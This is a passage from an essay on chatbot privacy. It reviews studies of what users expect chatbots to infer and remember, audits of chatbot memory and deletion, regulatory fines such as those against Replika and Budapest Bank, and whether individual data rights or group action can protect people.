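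The Reflective Layer results come from 18 people in the US who were mostly young and rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5. Fifteen used chatbots daily. Even if they had been a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 55% to 91%. The tool also chose half of the inferences for their sensitivity, so 10.2% is not an error rate for everything it produced. Participants had also agreed to try a research tool, and someone who found the same inference in her employer's files would probably be less curious and more upset.

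### What people expect a chatbot to work out and remember

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can foresee what a model will infer. They showed 240 Americans short texts, each of which let a language model infer one fact about the writer, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely the model was to infer each of eight facts. They identified the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Frequent chatbot users did no better than occasional ones.

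The researchers then revealed the fact and asked participants to rewrite the text to hide it, which worked 28% of the time. In one text, the writer said people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model could still infer the job. The texts were synthetic online comments and the facts were demographic, so the study does not show how well people foresee inferences about their moods. But it is a good reason for a notice to name the inferences, because readers guess badly when it doesn't.

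People also misjudge what a chatbot remembers. Many people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that a chatbot's memory ended with the conversation, and would open a new chat to reset it. Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets* (2026), and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them.

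Users of companion apps know more about memory, but that memory also leads them to disclose more. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), some were sure that the provider kept its own copy of everything, but the companion's memory made the relationship feel closer, so they gradually told it more. Someone who consents at sign-up therefore expects to reveal much less than she eventually will.

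Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 British chatbot users in *Hoovered up as a data point*. Only 23.7% said they had read the privacy policy, and 7.1% had opted out of having their chats used to train models. About 29% knew that they could opt out, so most of those who knew had not done it. Of all respondents, 36% wrongly thought opting out would also remove what the model had already learned from them.

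Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 regular users in Britain in mid-2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). They found that 54% did not know their chats could be used to train models, and 14% knew they could opt out. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 76% had heard of training on chats. The difference may come partly from the questions, since that survey began by explaining model training.

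People who confide in chatbots do not seem to protect themselves any better. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) showed different privacy controls to different participants, and only 14% of those shown the training opt-out had used it in emotional conversations. Participants were also much less willing to use a chatbot that offered an opt-out than one that let them delete their data. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) found that many people who used chatbots for mental health support skipped or skimmed the privacy policies. One participant said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN".

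*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), another study of people who use chatbots for mental health, found that those who knew a lot about companies' data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful. This finding favors safe defaults over longer notices.

### Do the controls work for those who use them?

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers chatted as two invented people with unusual personal details, then questioned the chatbots. If a chatbot repeated one of the details, it had almost certainly stored it. The memory visible to users contained about 20% less than the chatbots had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, the chatbots disclosed far less, but all five still repeated some details, including some about health and self-harm.

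The audit also found that people can create a profile by accident. When the invented users pasted in text that happened to contain a word like "remember", Copilot stored 25% more personal details and Claude 15% more.

OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. Of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues collected, 7% contained special-category data, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. These figures rely on labels from a language model, which agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that ChatGPT created over 95% of memory entries without being asked to remember anything. They also found that it recorded passing symptoms as lasting traits, so a user who mentioned a bad week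 of sleep could be recorded as having insomnia.

Companies have a mixed record of answering formal requests. Between 2015 and 2019, Jacob Leon Kröger and colleagues posed as ordinary customers and sent three rounds of access requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany. Depending on the round, the companies fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, and about a fifth to a quarter of the companies could not be reached or never replied. Results got worse between 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and the end of the study in 2019.

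Regulators reported better results in 2024, when 32 European data protection authorities examined how 1,185 organisations handled access requests. Two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average to high. But they relied largely on what organisations said about themselves, whereas Kröger's team tested what a customer receives. Neither method easily catches a company that leaves its inferences out of the reply, because the person asking doesn't know what the reply should contain.

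The closest test of whether companies honor objections comes from the United States, where browsers can automatically signal to websites that a user opts out of the sale of personal data. Consumer Reports tested this signal on 40 online retailers in 2025, and 12 appeared to ignore it.

### Complaints, Replika and a Hungarian bank

Contacts to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises several of the largest technology companies, rose by 45% in 2025. In the first months of 2026 they were 60% above the 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026). Other European authorities have seen the same trend, and the main explanation is that people now use language models to write their complaints. The figures are not specific to complaints about AI or inferred moods, but they suggest that many people wanted to complain before and found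 it too much work. Unless the authorities get more staff, complaints may wait longer.

In the best-known decision on a chatbot that responds to people's feelings, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to immediately stop processing the data of Italian users of its companion app, Replika. The Garante issued the order in February 2023 after press reports and its own tests, and was worried about children and emotionally fragile people. The app had no working age check and gave minors unsuitable replies. In June 2023, the Garante suspended the order on conditions that included an age gate and a better privacy notice.

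In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing at the time of the 2023 order, that its privacy notice had been inadequate, and that it had failed to verify users' ages. The age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient. The Garante also opened a second inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind the app. The breaches all concerned duties that apply to any company, so the fine did not settle whether a companion app may infer its users' moods. Replika was also one of the five chatbots that gave back details after deletion in the 2026 audit by Jarin and colleagues.

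In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) for using software to rate callers' emotions from recordings of customer service calls, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The bank rated callers so that staff could decide whom to ring back first, and claimed legitimate interests as its legal basis. Callers did not know about the analysis and had no way to object, although the bank's own impact assessment had rated the processing high-risk.

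### Can individual rights carry this load?

Most of the evidence on users supports the view that they cannot understand and use these protections. *From Defense to Advocacy* (Wei, Carney and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "blind spot" for information that an algorithm has about a person but she does not. She cannot consent to an inference in her blind spot, object to it or judge its risks. The paper also describes an "accuracy trap", in which people can correct facts but not the interpretations that a system draws from them. The accuracy trap overstates the weakness of EU law, where consent and objection can also cover accurate inferences.

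One proposed remedy is a software agent that works for the user, simulates what others could infer about her, and advises her on what to reveal. The rewriting experiment offers some support for this idea: ChatGPT hid the revealed fact in 50% of the texts, compared with 28% for people. But the agent would need to read nearly everything she writes, and its simulations would create an inferred profile that also needs protection.

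Defenders of individual rights can reply that a right can be effective even if few people use it. OQ's challenge to her SCHUFA score led to a ruling that covered everyone whom a lender refuses on the basis of such a score. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memory entries only because users had exercised their right of access and donated the results.

Organisations can also combine many small requests into one case. More than 170 French Uber drivers complained to a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which took their complaints to the French regulator. The case passed to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, and in January 2024 the Dutch authority announced a €10 million fine. Among other things, it found that Uber had made access requests needlessly complicated. A single driver's complaint would probably not have led to this fine.

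Regulators seldom fine anyone. In January 2025, noyb calculated that an average of only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities had ended in a fine. Replika's fine came more than two years after the Garante's emergency order. The drivers also knew that they had lost work or pay, whereas a chatbot user has no reason to complain that its advice has changed until someone tells her. Individual rights therefore work best as a way for a few determined people, and the groups behind them, to start a case. The Omnibus clause on abusive access requests could make such cases harder to start. Regulators need to investigate hidden inferences without waiting for a complaint, as the Garante did with Replika.

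Group action is particularly useful when an inference is embarrassing, because few people want to go to court over software labelling them depressed. In 2022, in a case German consumer associations brought against Meta, the CJEU held that national law may let such associations sue over data protection breaches without a mandate from anyone affected, which would mean no individual has to come forward.

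At work, employees' representatives can also act before the inference happens. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court held that a works council could not stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer had no access to the data. An employer that supplied the chatbot and could read its profiles would be in a much weaker position. Its works council could insist on switching off mood inference for everybody, so the woman with the sick-leave note would not have to refuse it herself.
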